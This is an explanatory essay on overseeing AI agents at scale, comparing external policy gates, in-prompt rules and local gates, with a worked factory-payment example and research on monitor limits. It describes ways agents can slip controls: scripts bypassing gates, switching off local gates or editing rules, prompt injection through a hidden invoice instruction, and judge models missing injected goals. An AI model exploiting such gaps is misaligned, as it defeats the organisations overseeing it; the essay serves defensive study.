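# Central oversight of large numbers of AI agents across organisations and countries

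## What is central oversight of AI agents, and why is it disputed?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through other software, observes the result and repeats until it finishes the task. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some run thousands at once. Central oversight is the attempt to keep track of all of them from one place, usually with a governance platform. This is software, separate from the agents, that lists them, checks what they try to do, keeps records and reports to the people responsible.

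Large software companies now sell such platforms. Microsoft (2025) launched one of them, Agent 365, promising that IT leaders can track every agent in their organisation, "eliminating blind spots". But Juraj Mavračić argues in a 2026 opinion piece, *Governing AI that actually listens*, that once agents multiply and spread, "central oversight collapses". Neither is neutral, since Microsoft sells the platform and Mavračić directs a company that develops an alternative. Who is right depends a good deal on what happens inside an agent between an instruction and its consequences.

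### From instruction to payment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as having three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, turning the model's outputs into actions and feeding the outcomes back as new inputs. The scaffold is further software that gives the model access to particular tools and services.

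Suppose a factory's purchasing agent is told to order 200 air filters from an approved supplier for no more than €5,000, and to pay the invoice once the goods arrive. The harness passes this instruction to the model with a list of the available tools: a supplier database, an ordering system, the warehouse records and a payment system. The model produces only text, so it cannot look anything up by itself. It first outputs a short formatted request to search the supplier database for filter prices. Such a request to an outside system is called a tool call. The harness sends the request, receives the answer and adds it to the text that the model processes next.

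Say the database returns two suppliers, one charging €19 a filter and the other €21, and only the more expensive one is on the approved list. The model's next output is a tool call that orders 200 filters at €21, for a total of €4,200, and the ordering system returns an order number. When the filters arrive, the loop starts again. The model compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse record, then makes a tool call to pay the supplier €4,200. The payment system confirms the payment, the model writes a closing message, and the loop ends.

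The reasoning loop is the part of this cycle in which the model works out what to do next, before the harness sends anything. The model chose between the two suppliers at this stage, and the choice alone changed nothing outside the agent. The factory was committed to a purchase only when the order reached the ordering system, and money moved only when the payment call reached the payment system.

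Nobody wrote out the sequence in advance, either. If the approved supplier had run out of stock, the model might have looked for another one, split the order or stopped to ask. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent from a fixed workflow by this loop, which leaves room to change strategy. They also warn against reading too much into words like "plan". By this they mean that an agent produces outputs we would associate with planning if they came from a person.

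An agent may also hand over part of its work to other agents. The purchasing agent could start three sub-agents, each to get a quotation from a different supplier, and combine their answers. Each sub-agent has its own reasoning loop and can make tool calls.

### What a governance platform does

A platform does four jobs around this process: it registers agents, permits or blocks their actions, records what they did, and reports on it.

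An agent should be entered in the registry, the list of known agents, before it first acts. Microsoft says that an entry in Agent 365 includes the agent's name, publisher, owner, permissions, deployment status and usage, as well as the data and tools it can reach. The factory's entry might name the head of procurement as owner and list the four systems that the agent may call. Some agents are registered late. Microsoft says that its registry also covers "shadow agents", which staff run without registering them. These may have been running for weeks before anyone finds them.

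The platform permits or blocks each action before it happens. This requires a gate that every tool call must pass before it takes effect, and a policy engine that applies the rules and determines whether the call may pass. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a system. According to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against stored policies before allowing or denying access. Customers can write the policies in ordinary language or in Cedar, a language AWS developed for setting permissions. The factory might require a person's approval for any payment above €5,000. The €4,200 payment would then go through, but a call to pay €42,000 because of a misplaced digit would wait for a person to review it.

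Recording happens during the action but is useful only afterwards. AWS logs each gate decision so that security and compliance teams can audit it. A fuller record contains the agent's whole execution path, which is the ordered list of steps it took on a task, for example searching for a supplier, placing the order, comparing it with the invoice and making the payment.

Reports come last, usually as a dashboard, a screen that condenses the records into counts, charts and alerts. The head of procurement might see how many agents are active, how many calls the gate refused this week, and a green or red mark for compliance. An alert can prompt someone to switch the agent off before its next payment, but it does not reverse a payment that the bank has already made.

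Of the four jobs, only permitting or blocking can directly stop a tool call before it takes effect. Registration supports this by establishing which permissions the gate should apply to each agent. A product may do some of these jobs well and others hardly at all, so a company with a governance platform may still be unable to stop an agent's next action.

### How many agents there are to oversee

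Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published some of the few concrete figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing the company's September 2026 announcement, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic said that all of the agents' actions pass through an online monitor before execution. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions, an average of more than 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total.

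A second monitor reviews the agents' activity after the fact. It flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The company reported these figures itself, and outsiders cannot tell from a count of blocked actions how many harmful ones passed. Still, the figures suggest that at this scale machines do nearly all of the overseeing and people see only a very small share of the activity.

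An AI laboratory is not a typical employer. For ordinary companies, the figures are mostly expectations, and they come from people with something to sell. TK Anand, an executive vice-president at the software company Oracle, told Goldstuck, in *Oracle AI World*, that a company which wanted agents "running every part of your business" would need hundreds of thousands of them. He was announcing Oracle's own agent registry. IDC's analysts predict roughly 1.3 billion agents in operation worldwide by 2028, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new Agent 365 platform is a one-stop shop*. These numbers are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted agents working at the same moment, whereas Anand was talking about a company's whole fleet, meaning all the agents it is responsible for, whether or not they are busy.

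David Baum, who heads a governance vendor called Roval, says in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap* that when a board asks how many agents the business has, the most common answer is probably still "I don't know". His company sells a remedy, so his estimate deserves some caution, but he gives specific reasons. Agents are not listed in infrastructure inventories because they are not servers. They can't be counted as applications either, since a single subscription product may contain ten of them, some switched on by default. They often act with a user's credentials but may use them 200 times an hour, which tools for monitoring staff accounts are not designed for. Baum also describes developers who build an agent as a side project, change jobs and forget to turn it off.

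Anand does not think companies can keep employees from building agents, but he says they can monitor the agents and turn off any that break the rules. He concedes that Oracle will have less control over agents that run on other companies' platforms than over those on its own.

### The case against central platforms

Mavračić thinks this approach puts the controls in the wrong place. His piece was published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that describes itself as policy neutral and says it publishes contributed opinions to show its members a range of views. He is the founding director of Symbiotic Dynamics. According to his own version of *Governing AI That Actually Listens*, the company develops "Policy Cards", a product of the kind he recommends, in which agents carry their own rules. The piece offers arguments and examples but no measurements, such as tests of a platform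 or counts of the violations one missed. His claims may be correct, but they need evidence from other sources.

His main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger that became popular in early 2026. According to its documentation, people run OpenClaw on their own laptop or server, where it links chat apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram to AI agents. A user can send a task from a phone and have an agent on their home computer fill in a web form or summarise an inbox. For large jobs, the documentation recommends splitting the work among sub-agents.

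No company hosts the service. The foundation that maintains the software receives a daily update check containing the version number and a few technical facts about the machine. Users can switch this check off, and the foundation never receives their prompts or messages. Mavračić writes that "central visibility disappears" once people deploy such agents.

That is plainly so for the makers of OpenClaw, but less clear for an employer. A team can share one installation on one server, and its requests still go to the model's provider unless the model runs locally. OpenClaw's central component is called a "control plane", the same term Microsoft uses for Agent 365. But no one can see every installation from a single place.

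From this example and a few others Mavračić draws a general case, which contains three separate claims.

He first argues that central platforms sit outside the reasoning loop and therefore "cannot enforce rules at the exact instant a decision is made". His reason is that models are unpredictable in a way older software was not. Their outputs shift with every change of context, and a model can reach the same goal by thousands of different paths, most of which nobody could map beforehand. By the time a reviewer has finished a checklist, the live system has changed. His example is a medical device that must decide at two in the morning whether to give a patient insulin.

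Mavračić's argument is persuasive about checklists, but it groups platforms with inventories, risk registers and after-the-fact reviews, and a platform that acts as a gate is not much like any of these. The argument also depends heavily on the meaning of "decision", which could be the point when the model chooses to pay the supplier or the slightly later point when the agent sends the payment call to the bank. The question to test is whether a platform that stays outside the reasoning loop can still stop the call between those two points, and for which rules that would be enough.

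He claims that an organisation may see "all systems green" on its dashboard when nobody has checked what its agents are actually doing. He adds that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology demand continuing oversight of actual behaviour, not just documents about process. (The version on his company's website omits the green dashboard and says only that such frameworks "often" demand this.) As he suggests, a green mark might mean either that the platform examined every action and found nothing wrong, or only that it received no reports of problems from the agents it knows about. How much of the agents' behaviour does the platform check, and what do the law and the framework actually require?

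Mavračić's remaining claim is that oversight collapses as agents multiply, either when one agent "spawns 10 more" or when ten thousand operate across different environments and jurisdictions. The numbers are illustrations, and on the company's website they become "several others" and "thousands". He treats this growth as one problem, but it may well be several. If the purchasing agent starts three sub-agents, it matters whether the registry lists them, whether they also lose a permission that the factory withdraws from the first agent, and whether the €5,000 limit applies to each of them or to all of them together. If one of the three then deals with a supplier's agent in another country, the factory's platform may have no authority over the supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues, who group deployments by who governs them, expect some failures in such cases to be beyond the reach of any single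 organisation's controls. The third question is whether central oversight collapses under these conditions, or weakens in some of them and holds in others.

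## Can rules be enforced from outside the agent at the moment it acts?

A platform outside the agent can enforce a rule after the model has chosen an action but before the action is carried out. Mavračić is right that the platform cannot intervene in the choice itself, so the factory's platform cannot prevent the model from choosing to make the mistaken €42,000 payment. But a gate can hold the call before it reaches the payment system.

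Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, report that industry has converged on checking rules at the point where an action takes effect, because a model's reasoning varies from one run to the next. They cite products from Microsoft and Cisco, and a joint advisory by American and allied cybersecurity agencies that recommends checking the rules at every call, not just when the agent starts. Agreement on where to put a check does not show that a given check works, but computer security has had a standard for judging that since the 1970s.

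### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for an expert panel that no available system could do this safely. The panel worried most about a "malicious user" who writes his own programs to switch off the controls. The controls in operating systems of the time were designed only for accidents, and the panel saw little chance of making these systems secure by adding more controls later.

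This work produced the idea of the reference monitor, a single component between programs and everything they might try to reach, such as files and devices. It permits or refuses each attempt according to stored rules. It must be invoked for every attempt, and it must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it controls cannot change it or its rules. It must also be small enough for people to examine completely and verify. Anderson did not think testing could replace this examination. Specialist "tiger teams" had succeeded in every known attempt to break into a system, and he wrote that a failed attempt would show only that the system's security was unknown.

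Many AI agents can write and run programs, like the user the panel feared. An agent can cause trouble this way without bad intentions, because a script may be the quickest way to finish its task.

A gate is always invoked only if every route from the purchasing agent to the bank runs through it. If the agent can also open a browser and log in to the bank's website, a gate on the payment tool achieves little. One precaution is to store the bank password in the gate and never give it to the agent.

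Checks that are part of the agent's own program may not meet the tamper-proof condition. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that output filters and self-critique steps run inside the agent's process, where an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them. The paper contains no experiments, and two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that offers a policy engine of the kind the paper recommends. However, this argument does not depend on Kyvvu's product.

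Nobody can verify a language model as a reference monitor requires, because it has far too many parameters to examine and the same input can lead to different outputs. A policy engine with a few hundred written rules comes much closer to meeting that requirement. Kaptein and colleagues also want the engine to be deterministic, meaning that the same facts always produce the same verdict, so that an auditor can reproduce it later. They note that it has become popular to have one agent judge another. In their scheme, the engine stays in place and checks the agent's judgement as one more step.

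### One payment, step by step

Joshi and colleagues have built a prototype gate and policy engine called AgenticRei. Applied to the factory, it would work roughly as follows.

The model outputs a tool call to pay the supplier €4,200. The agent's software confirms that the amount, account and invoice number are in the expected fields. The gate then intercepts the call before anything reaches the payment system.

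The gate then reduces the call to a statement of who is requesting what action on which resource, such as the purchasing agent requesting payment of a particular invoice. It also adds any category that the rules refer to, such as whether the payment counts as high-value. If a person has approved the payment, the gate receives the approval as a digital credential, which it discards if the rules do not name the issuer as trusted. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook. If the gate labels a €42,000 payment as ordinary, the engine will apply the wrong rule without any sign of an error.

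Next, the policy engine searches for matching rules and refuses any action that no rule permits. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the factory's situation, the rules forbid a payments agent to make high-value payments on its own but permit them if a treasury officer has approved, and the permission overrides the ban. With a threshold of €5,000, the factory's €4,200 payment would need only an ordinary permission, and the €42,000 payment would need a credential from the head of procurement.

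If the gate permits the call, it continues to the payment system. Otherwise the agent receives a message that the call violates a rule, and the loop continues without the payment. The model may then try something else, which the gate will also check. A permission can also carry a duty, such as filing a report on the payment within 15 days. The software records the duty and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline, but it cannot make the agent file the report.

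Finally, the gate records the rule that matched, how long the check took, the issuers of any credentials and a digital fingerprint of the rules in force. An investigator can use the fingerprint to identify which version of the rules let the payment through. The record leaves out the actual values, so it does not allow a full reconstruction. The log also has no protection that would reveal later tampering.

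Joshi and colleagues say that none of this protects the agent's reasoning. They compare the approach to an operating system, which cannot stop someone from tricking a user into running a malicious program but can limit what the program does. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. The model may follow the instruction. If the rules allow payments only to approved accounts, the gate still blocks the call. Without such a rule, the payment goes through.

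AgenticRei is still a prototype. It checks whether a credential names a trusted issuer but not whether the signature is genuine, and work to connect it to commercial agent software is under way. The paper demonstrates the rules through examples but does not measure how many forbidden actions the gate would stop in practice.

### How long a check takes

In preliminary measurements, a complete check by AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds. Searching the rules took less than one millisecond, and communication between the programs took the rest. The engine ran on the same machine as the software that called it, so these figures don't include the time needed to send requests over a network.

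An engine on another continent would add a network round trip. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes at least 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres of cable and back, and longer on real routes.

The model itself usually takes longer than either a local or a distant check. In *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), a model reasoned about a set of written rules before each action, and this reasoning alone took 0.65 seconds on average. Kaptein and colleagues also expect the model to account for most of an agent's running time, and they report observing tasks with thousands of steps. On a task with 1,000 steps, a local check would add up to ten seconds, a check 10,000 kilometres away about two minutes or more, and the model's reasoning about the rules almost eleven minutes. These figures come from different systems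 and only indicate orders of magnitude, but they suggest that delay is not a good reason to reject an outside check, even a distant one, for purchasing, email and other office work.

Physical devices such as insulin devices and robot arms need the check to run on the device or close to it, though not always because of speed. In Mavračić's example of the insulin device, glucose levels change over minutes, so a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters, but a lost connection at two in the morning matters a great deal. A robot arm that is about to strike someone cannot wait for a reply from another continent.

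The longest delays occur when the engine refers an action to a person. The €42,000 payment might wait until the head of procurement comes in the next morning. That delay is acceptable for one payment but not for hundreds. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer facing "a wall of context under time pressure" may approve everything. They conclude that the engine should select the few actions that need a person and show the reviewer the relevant part of the execution path.

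### Checks that come too late or that an agent can skip

Kaptein and colleagues think the most important choice in building such a system is whether to check actions before or after they happen. An engine that only reads the logs afterwards cannot stop a payment, but its findings may keep the same agent from starting its next task.

Many companies may be able to check an agent's actions only afterwards. A 2026 blog post from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that most organisations can log what their AI systems did but cannot interrupt what they are about to do. Some already have software that scores risks or detects anomalies, but the work goes ahead anyway because nothing between the agent and its tools acts on the results. The post gives no survey figures. If it is right, Mavračić accurately describes many existing installations, even though he is wrong about what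 a platform outside the agent could do.

Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish voluntary checks, where the agent asks the engine for a verdict but can skip the request, from enforced checks, where no action can take effect until the engine has evaluated it. In their view, only enforced checks provide a guarantee that anyone can verify.

A product description does not always show whether a check is enforced or voluntary. The paper describes agents calling Kyvvu's engine before each step and waiting for its decision. That check is voluntary unless the payment system rejects every payment that lacks the engine's approval, because an agent could otherwise skip the call and still pay. The factory could test this by sending a small payment without approval.

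#### Agents from other companies

When a company uses an agent run by another company, it can often check the agent's actions only afterwards. Suppose the factory rents an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent runs on the vendor's servers and sends its replies through the vendor's mail system, and the factory receives a log. The factory cannot add a check that runs before an email goes out. According to Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a market analysis from August 2026, such an agent may reveal neither its plan nor its actions. The customer then has only a description of what the agent can do and the vendor's claims about how it behaves.

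The factory still controls its own systems. If the rented agent has to look up orders in the factory's customer database, the factory can put a gate in front of the database and refuse some queries. This can limit what the agent learns, but not what it writes to customers.

#### Code that the agent writes

An agent with permission to run code may write a script that makes 300 payments. The gate then receives a single tool call to run the script. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine cannot detect violations inside the script unless the surrounding software splits the script into steps and submits each one for checking. The script might also bypass the gate by contacting the payment system directly.

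Their remedy is either to prevent the agent from running code or to confine the code to a sandbox, a closed environment whose only exits pass through the gate. They say that connecting such a sandbox to the policy engine is still an open engineering problem. They also propose comparing a fingerprint of the agent's definition with the registered version at the start of each task. This would reveal an agent that had rewritten its own instructions since the previous task, but not one that rewrites them partway through a task. They describe enforcement as "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant", which fairly describes how far the always-invoked condition holds for agents that write code.

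#### Actions that take time

Unlike a payment, which happens at one moment, carrying a load across a room may take a robot a minute, and someone can step into its path after the gate has permitted the movement. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a control layer outside the agent for such cases in 1,000 randomised trials. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that filtered actions before they began did equally well.

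When conditions changed during an action, the unsafe action continued in every case without monitoring and in 22.2% of cases with the new layer. The tests were all run in simulation, and the layer missed a few unauthorised actions even at the start. Still, the result suggests that physical agents need a check that keeps running during the action as well as one before it.

#### When the policy engine fails

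If every action has to wait for the engine, a breakdown affects every agent. The organisation can either let the agents carry on without checks (failing open) or block them all (failing closed). Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees, and recommend backup engines to make breakdowns rare. AgenticRei denies the action whenever an error occurs, a check takes too long or no rule applies. According to ISACA's post, an organisation that has not chosen between these options in advance has created a new point of failure.

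Blocking is not always safe. The factory loses some money and annoys its suppliers if it can't make purchases for a day, but a device that withholds every insulin dose could seriously harm the patient. One solution from robotics is the Simplex architecture, which Qin and colleagues mention. It lets a simple, thoroughly verified controller override a more capable one that engineers trust less. An insulin device could, for example, return to a fixed schedule set by a doctor until the engine is working again.

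An engine that works correctly can also block too much. Kaptein and colleagues note that several rules that each seem reasonable can together block most of an agent's useful work. They recommend running a new rule for a while in a mode that only logs its verdicts, then comparing those verdicts with real tasks before letting the rule block anything.

### What vendors intercept

Some products place their check somewhere other than the tool call. Forrester distinguishes six approaches, which control different things and have their own limits.

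| What the platform controls | How it does so | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The process | People lay down the steps and approval points in advance, and the agent works within them | Flexibility, because the constraints date from the design stage |
| The planning | The platform's own agents write and check the plan, then hand approved steps to the purchased agent | The purchased agent's ability to plan, often the reason for buying it |
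| The plan | The agent plans, and the platform checks the plan before execution | Reliability when the agent departs from its plan; plans are also hard to put into a standard form |
| Credentials and connections | The platform refuses the login or tool that an action needs | Any control over reasoning, or over harm that does not depend on a system it can deny |
| Identity | Each agent has a lasting identity, a human sponsor and a set of permissions | Control over how the agent uses the access it has |
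| Behaviour during the task | The platform compares the agent's behaviour with the usual pattern and can stop it midway | A check of the plan before the task starts |

Control over credentials and connections comes closest to a reference monitor. It also suits the factory's payments well, because the agent cannot pay anyone without the payment system. Control over the process can also be strong. Forrester describes a system that allows only one payment per invoice, regardless of how many agents try to pay it. The system can enforce this limit without any information about the agents' plans.

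Approaches that intervene earlier tend to restrict the agent more. Forrester argues that if the platform does all the planning, the agent becomes little more than an ordinary function call. Stopping an agent midway leaves it free to plan, but some of its steps will already have taken effect. Forrester does not think any single vendor covers the whole problem, and advises companies to combine credential controls with checks on plans or behaviour. Its analysis names no products and reports no tests, so it is more useful for understanding the options than for judging how well they work.

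### Rules that the agent reads for itself

Mavračić would put the rules inside the agent. He compares agents to employees, whom we hold responsible only after telling them what they may do, what they must not do and when they have to ask. Another good argument, a practical one, is that the model has the whole task in its context, whereas a gate receives only the tool call and perhaps a few facts about earlier steps. If a manager's email mentions that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, the model can take this into account even if nobody has written a rule about bankruptcy.

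Bandara and colleagues develop this argument and test it. They draw on psychology research suggesting that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone merely enforces them. In their system, a central server stores rules in four layers, which apply to every agent, to one workflow, to one agent, or only in special situations such as the failure of a supplier. Before each call to the model, software fetches the relevant rules and inserts them into the prompt, with a reason for each. Under a fixed instruction, the model must then compare its intended action with the rules, and proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person. It must also write out its reasoning, which the server stores.

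The test used four scenarios in a supermarket supply-chain system, and the researchers ran each one ten times with different wording. In the simplest, an agent looked up sales data, which the rules allowed. In the second, it was about to place an order for $45,000, although orders above $10,000 needed a person's approval. The third contained a manipulated request to contact a supplier not on the approved list. In the last, a supply disruption meant that a person had to review any change of supplier.

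The agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. One error involved the large order and the other involved the unapproved supplier. In both cases the model had the correct rules in its prompt and identified the conflict, but its reasoning led to the wrong conclusion.

Bandara and colleagues emphasise that all 19 escalations were justified, but the agent should have escalated 20 runs. The one it missed was an order for more than four times the limit. A gate that compares the amount with $10,000 would have caught this order, provided it read the amount correctly. The sample is also small, with forty runs of a single workflow, so by a standard statistical estimate the true success rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

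The paper also claims that rules within the agent's reasoning produce more consistent and robust behaviour than external enforcement. Its experiment cannot show this, because it did not include an external gate. It compared agents that had rules only with agents that had none, to measure the delay the rules added. The paper itself credits AgentSpec, a system that checks actions from outside the agent, with preventing more than 90% of unsafe code executions while adding milliseconds of delay. That figure comes from different tasks, so it does not show that external enforcement works better.

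Other evidence gives some reason for caution about relying on models to follow rules. Joshi and colleagues discuss A2AS, an industry framework that relies largely on the model to read and apply security rules. The A2AS paper acknowledges a problem it calls "security reasoning drift", in which variations in the model's reasoning lead it to misread the rules or follow them only in part. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a test for agents that plan physical tasks, in which the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous ones. The test measures whether agents recognise danger, which is not the same as following a written rule, and newer models may well do better.

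The main weakness, which a higher success rate would not remove, is that the same model both chooses the action and judges it. A hidden instruction in an invoice could cause the model to pay the wrong account and also to judge that the rules permit the payment. The record has the same problem because it consists of the model's own explanation of its reasoning. An auditor can see how the model justified the action but has no independent check on whether the rules allowed it.

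Bandara and colleagues accept much of this. They list prompt injection and model variability among their system's limitations, and they advise adding a deterministic check wherever a rule must hold without exception. Kaptein and colleagues, who take the opposing position, recommend keeping rules in the prompt because they make bad actions less likely. An agent that follows its instructions most of the time sends fewer forbidden calls to the gate and wastes less time on refusals. The two methods work better together than either alone, but only the gate can stop a call after the model has made the wrong choice.

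### A gate on the agent's own machine

Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "inside the agent", which can refer to the model's reasoning or to separate software on the same machine. Mavračić uses it in both senses. He wants the agent to be told the rules in a form it can understand, which suggests a prompt like the one Bandara and colleagues use. But he also describes a "layer" that travels with the agent, evaluates each situation and allows the action, blocks it or escalates. In his insulin example, this layer might suppress a risky dose and alert a clinician. Software that can suppress a dose the agent has already chosen is a gate outside the model's reasoning, even if it runs on the same device.

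*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents such a local gate, an open-source program that runs agents on the user's own machine. The model only proposes actions, and the program that hosts the agent authorises them, asking the user to confirm where necessary. It also keeps a record that people can replay after a failure. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety. AgenticRei was also running as a local gate when Joshi and colleagues measured its speed.

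A central team can write the rules for a local gate, send a copy to every machine and collect the records afterwards. Bandara and colleagues already distribute rules from a central server, although theirs go into the prompt, and the same server could supply rules to a gate instead. Most checks would then need no connection to headquarters. This answers much of Mavračić's objection, because the check takes place next to the agent, at the moment it acts, while the organisation keeps control of the rules. His own proposal also needs someone to write and update the rules, so it still involves a central authority.

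A local gate on a machine that has been offline for a week applies last week's rules, so it may still allow payments to a supplier that the factory has since removed from its list. A local gate also cannot enforce a limit on the agents' combined spending unless it receives data on what the other agents are spending.

The larger difficulty is that whoever controls the machine may also control the gate. On a company server, administrators can run the gate under a separate account that the agent cannot access. This is much harder on an employee's own laptop. An OpenClaw agent can run system commands there, and if it has its user's rights, it may be able to switch off the gate or edit the rules. The factory can protect itself by keeping another gate in front of its payment system, so that any payment from the laptop has to pass a check that neither the agent nor the employee can alter.

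## Which rules can an outside check enforce, and which can it not?

When a tool call arrives, a gate has to decide whether to allow it using only the proposed action, a record of earlier actions and any other facts the platform supplies. It can therefore enforce a limit on payments, but not a rule about what the agent will do tomorrow. To enforce a rule about what an email means, the gate has to rely on a judgement that may be wrong. Computer scientists had worked out much of this before AI agents existed.

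### Violations that show up in time

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, in the technical sense of rules that some particular bad thing never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at some finite point, and nothing the program does later can undo it. The factory's ban on unapproved payments above €5,000 is a safety property, because the violation is complete as soon as such a payment goes out.

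A monitor has access only to the run so far, not to the rest of the run or the other runs the program might have produced. It therefore has to evaluate each run by itself, based on what has already happened, and reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions.

Suppose a rule requires that everyone who asks for access to a database eventually gets it. The monitor can never identify a moment when the program broke this rule, because access might still come however long someone has waited. If the rule instead says that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the minute has passed. It still can't prevent the violation, because terminating the program doesn't give anyone access or stop time from passing. Schneider notes that these monitors can't enforce some safety properties either.

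An outside check also cannot enforce rules about what outsiders can infer. Suppose the purchasing agent has the factory's confidential maximum price for air filters, and its opening offers rise whenever the maximum rises. A supplier could learn to work out the maximum from the offer. No single negotiation reveals the leak, because detecting it requires knowing what the agent would have offered if the maximum had been different.

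When a monitor cannot enforce a rule, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one instead. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file, and the rule prevents the contents from leaking through a message. But it also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a monitor that stops everything never violates a safety property, but it also prevents the program from doing anything useful.

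### Holding a payment back

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor powers beyond terminating a program. An edit automaton can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

Suppose the factory requires the purchasing agent to eventually follow every payment with a confirmation to the accounts department. This rule is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still come later. An edit automaton can enforce it anyway. It holds each payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then releases the payment followed by the confirmation, so no payment goes out unconfirmed.

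*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint on AI agents, shows that this solution fails when the gate must permit or refuse each payment immediately and cannot reverse its decision. The proof compares two runs. In the first, the agent pays and later confirms, which obeys the rule, so a gate that never interferes with proper behaviour must let the payment through. In the second, the agent pays but never confirms. The two runs are identical at the moment of payment, so the gate lets the second payment through as well, and the money has gone by the time the confirmation is found to be missing.

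Whether the factory can hold a payment back depends on its bank and on the task. A transfer that goes out at the end of the day can wait for an afternoon confirmation. But if the confirmation has to quote a reference number that the bank issues only after payment, the agent and the gate would wait for each other forever. The factory could instead refuse any payment that has not already been confirmed. This rule is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but it would also block payments that the agent would have confirmed an hour later.

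### Three rules for one assistant

Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

The daily cap needs one counter for each recipient and day. Before each transfer, the gate adds the new amount to the total so far and refuses the transfer if the result exceeds the cap. If the cap is €10,000 and a supplier has already received €8,000 today, the gate refuses a further €4,200 because it would bring the total to €12,200. For the revocation rule, the gate only has to record that the user has revoked access and refuse every later attempt to send.

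Both checks block every violation and nothing else, as long as the gate receives the right facts. The cap needs a clock that the agent cannot change, and if the gate counts by account, a supplier with two account numbers could get two caps. The revocation rule works only if the revocation reaches the gate.

The gate can check the recipient exactly against the approved list, but no field in an email shows whether the text contains personal data. To enforce the rule about personal data, the gate has to send the text to a judge, usually another language model, which estimates how likely a violation is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the gate blocks the email.

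Ray also considers whether software can tell in advance if a set of rules could ever block anything. A company might use such a check to find a cap that never takes effect because of a typing error. Software can do this for caps and revocation. Totals only rise, so the software can treat every total above the cap as the same case, and recipients do not affect each other, so it needs to examine only one of them. But if the rules use two counters that can fall as well as rise, they can simulate any computer program, and no software can always predict what they will do. A gate could still enforce such rules one action at a time, but companies that want to check their rules in advance have a good reason to keep them simple.

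### What an imperfect judge costs

A judge can miss a violation or flag a proper action, causing a false block. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for any given information, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. Combining several judges or adding more software cannot improve on that limit if they all work from the same information. A judge with more information might do better.

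To see how far current models are from useful rates, Ray had 23 of them score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen attacker's goal higher than a randomly chosen user request ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better.

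A threshold was then chosen for each judge to keep misses below a target. With a target of 5%, the procedure set all 23 judges to block everything. This result reflects the small sample more than the models. Each threshold was based on half of the 35 violations, but the method needs at least 19 known violations to support a 5% target without blocking everything. A company that has recorded only a handful of violations would face the same problem.

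When the target was to miss at most 10% of violations, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed about 1% but blocked 78% of proper requests. When the target was 20%, it missed about 14%, but the margin of error reached 26%, too high to show that it met the target.

These figures may understate how well judges would perform in practice. The judges received only a bare instruction, without the earlier steps of the task, and some attackers' goals look harmless to anyone who doesn't know where they came from. On a separate set of 60 written-out actions, a seven-billion-parameter model missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of proper actions, again with the target at 10%.

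Another of Ray's experiments shows how much the origin of an instruction can matter. It used 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction for one call coming from the user and the other from untrusted data. A judge that received only the call could not have told them apart. When the judges also received the source, the seven-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A three-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest. A gate therefore needs to pass on where an instruction came from, and it needs a judge able to use that information.

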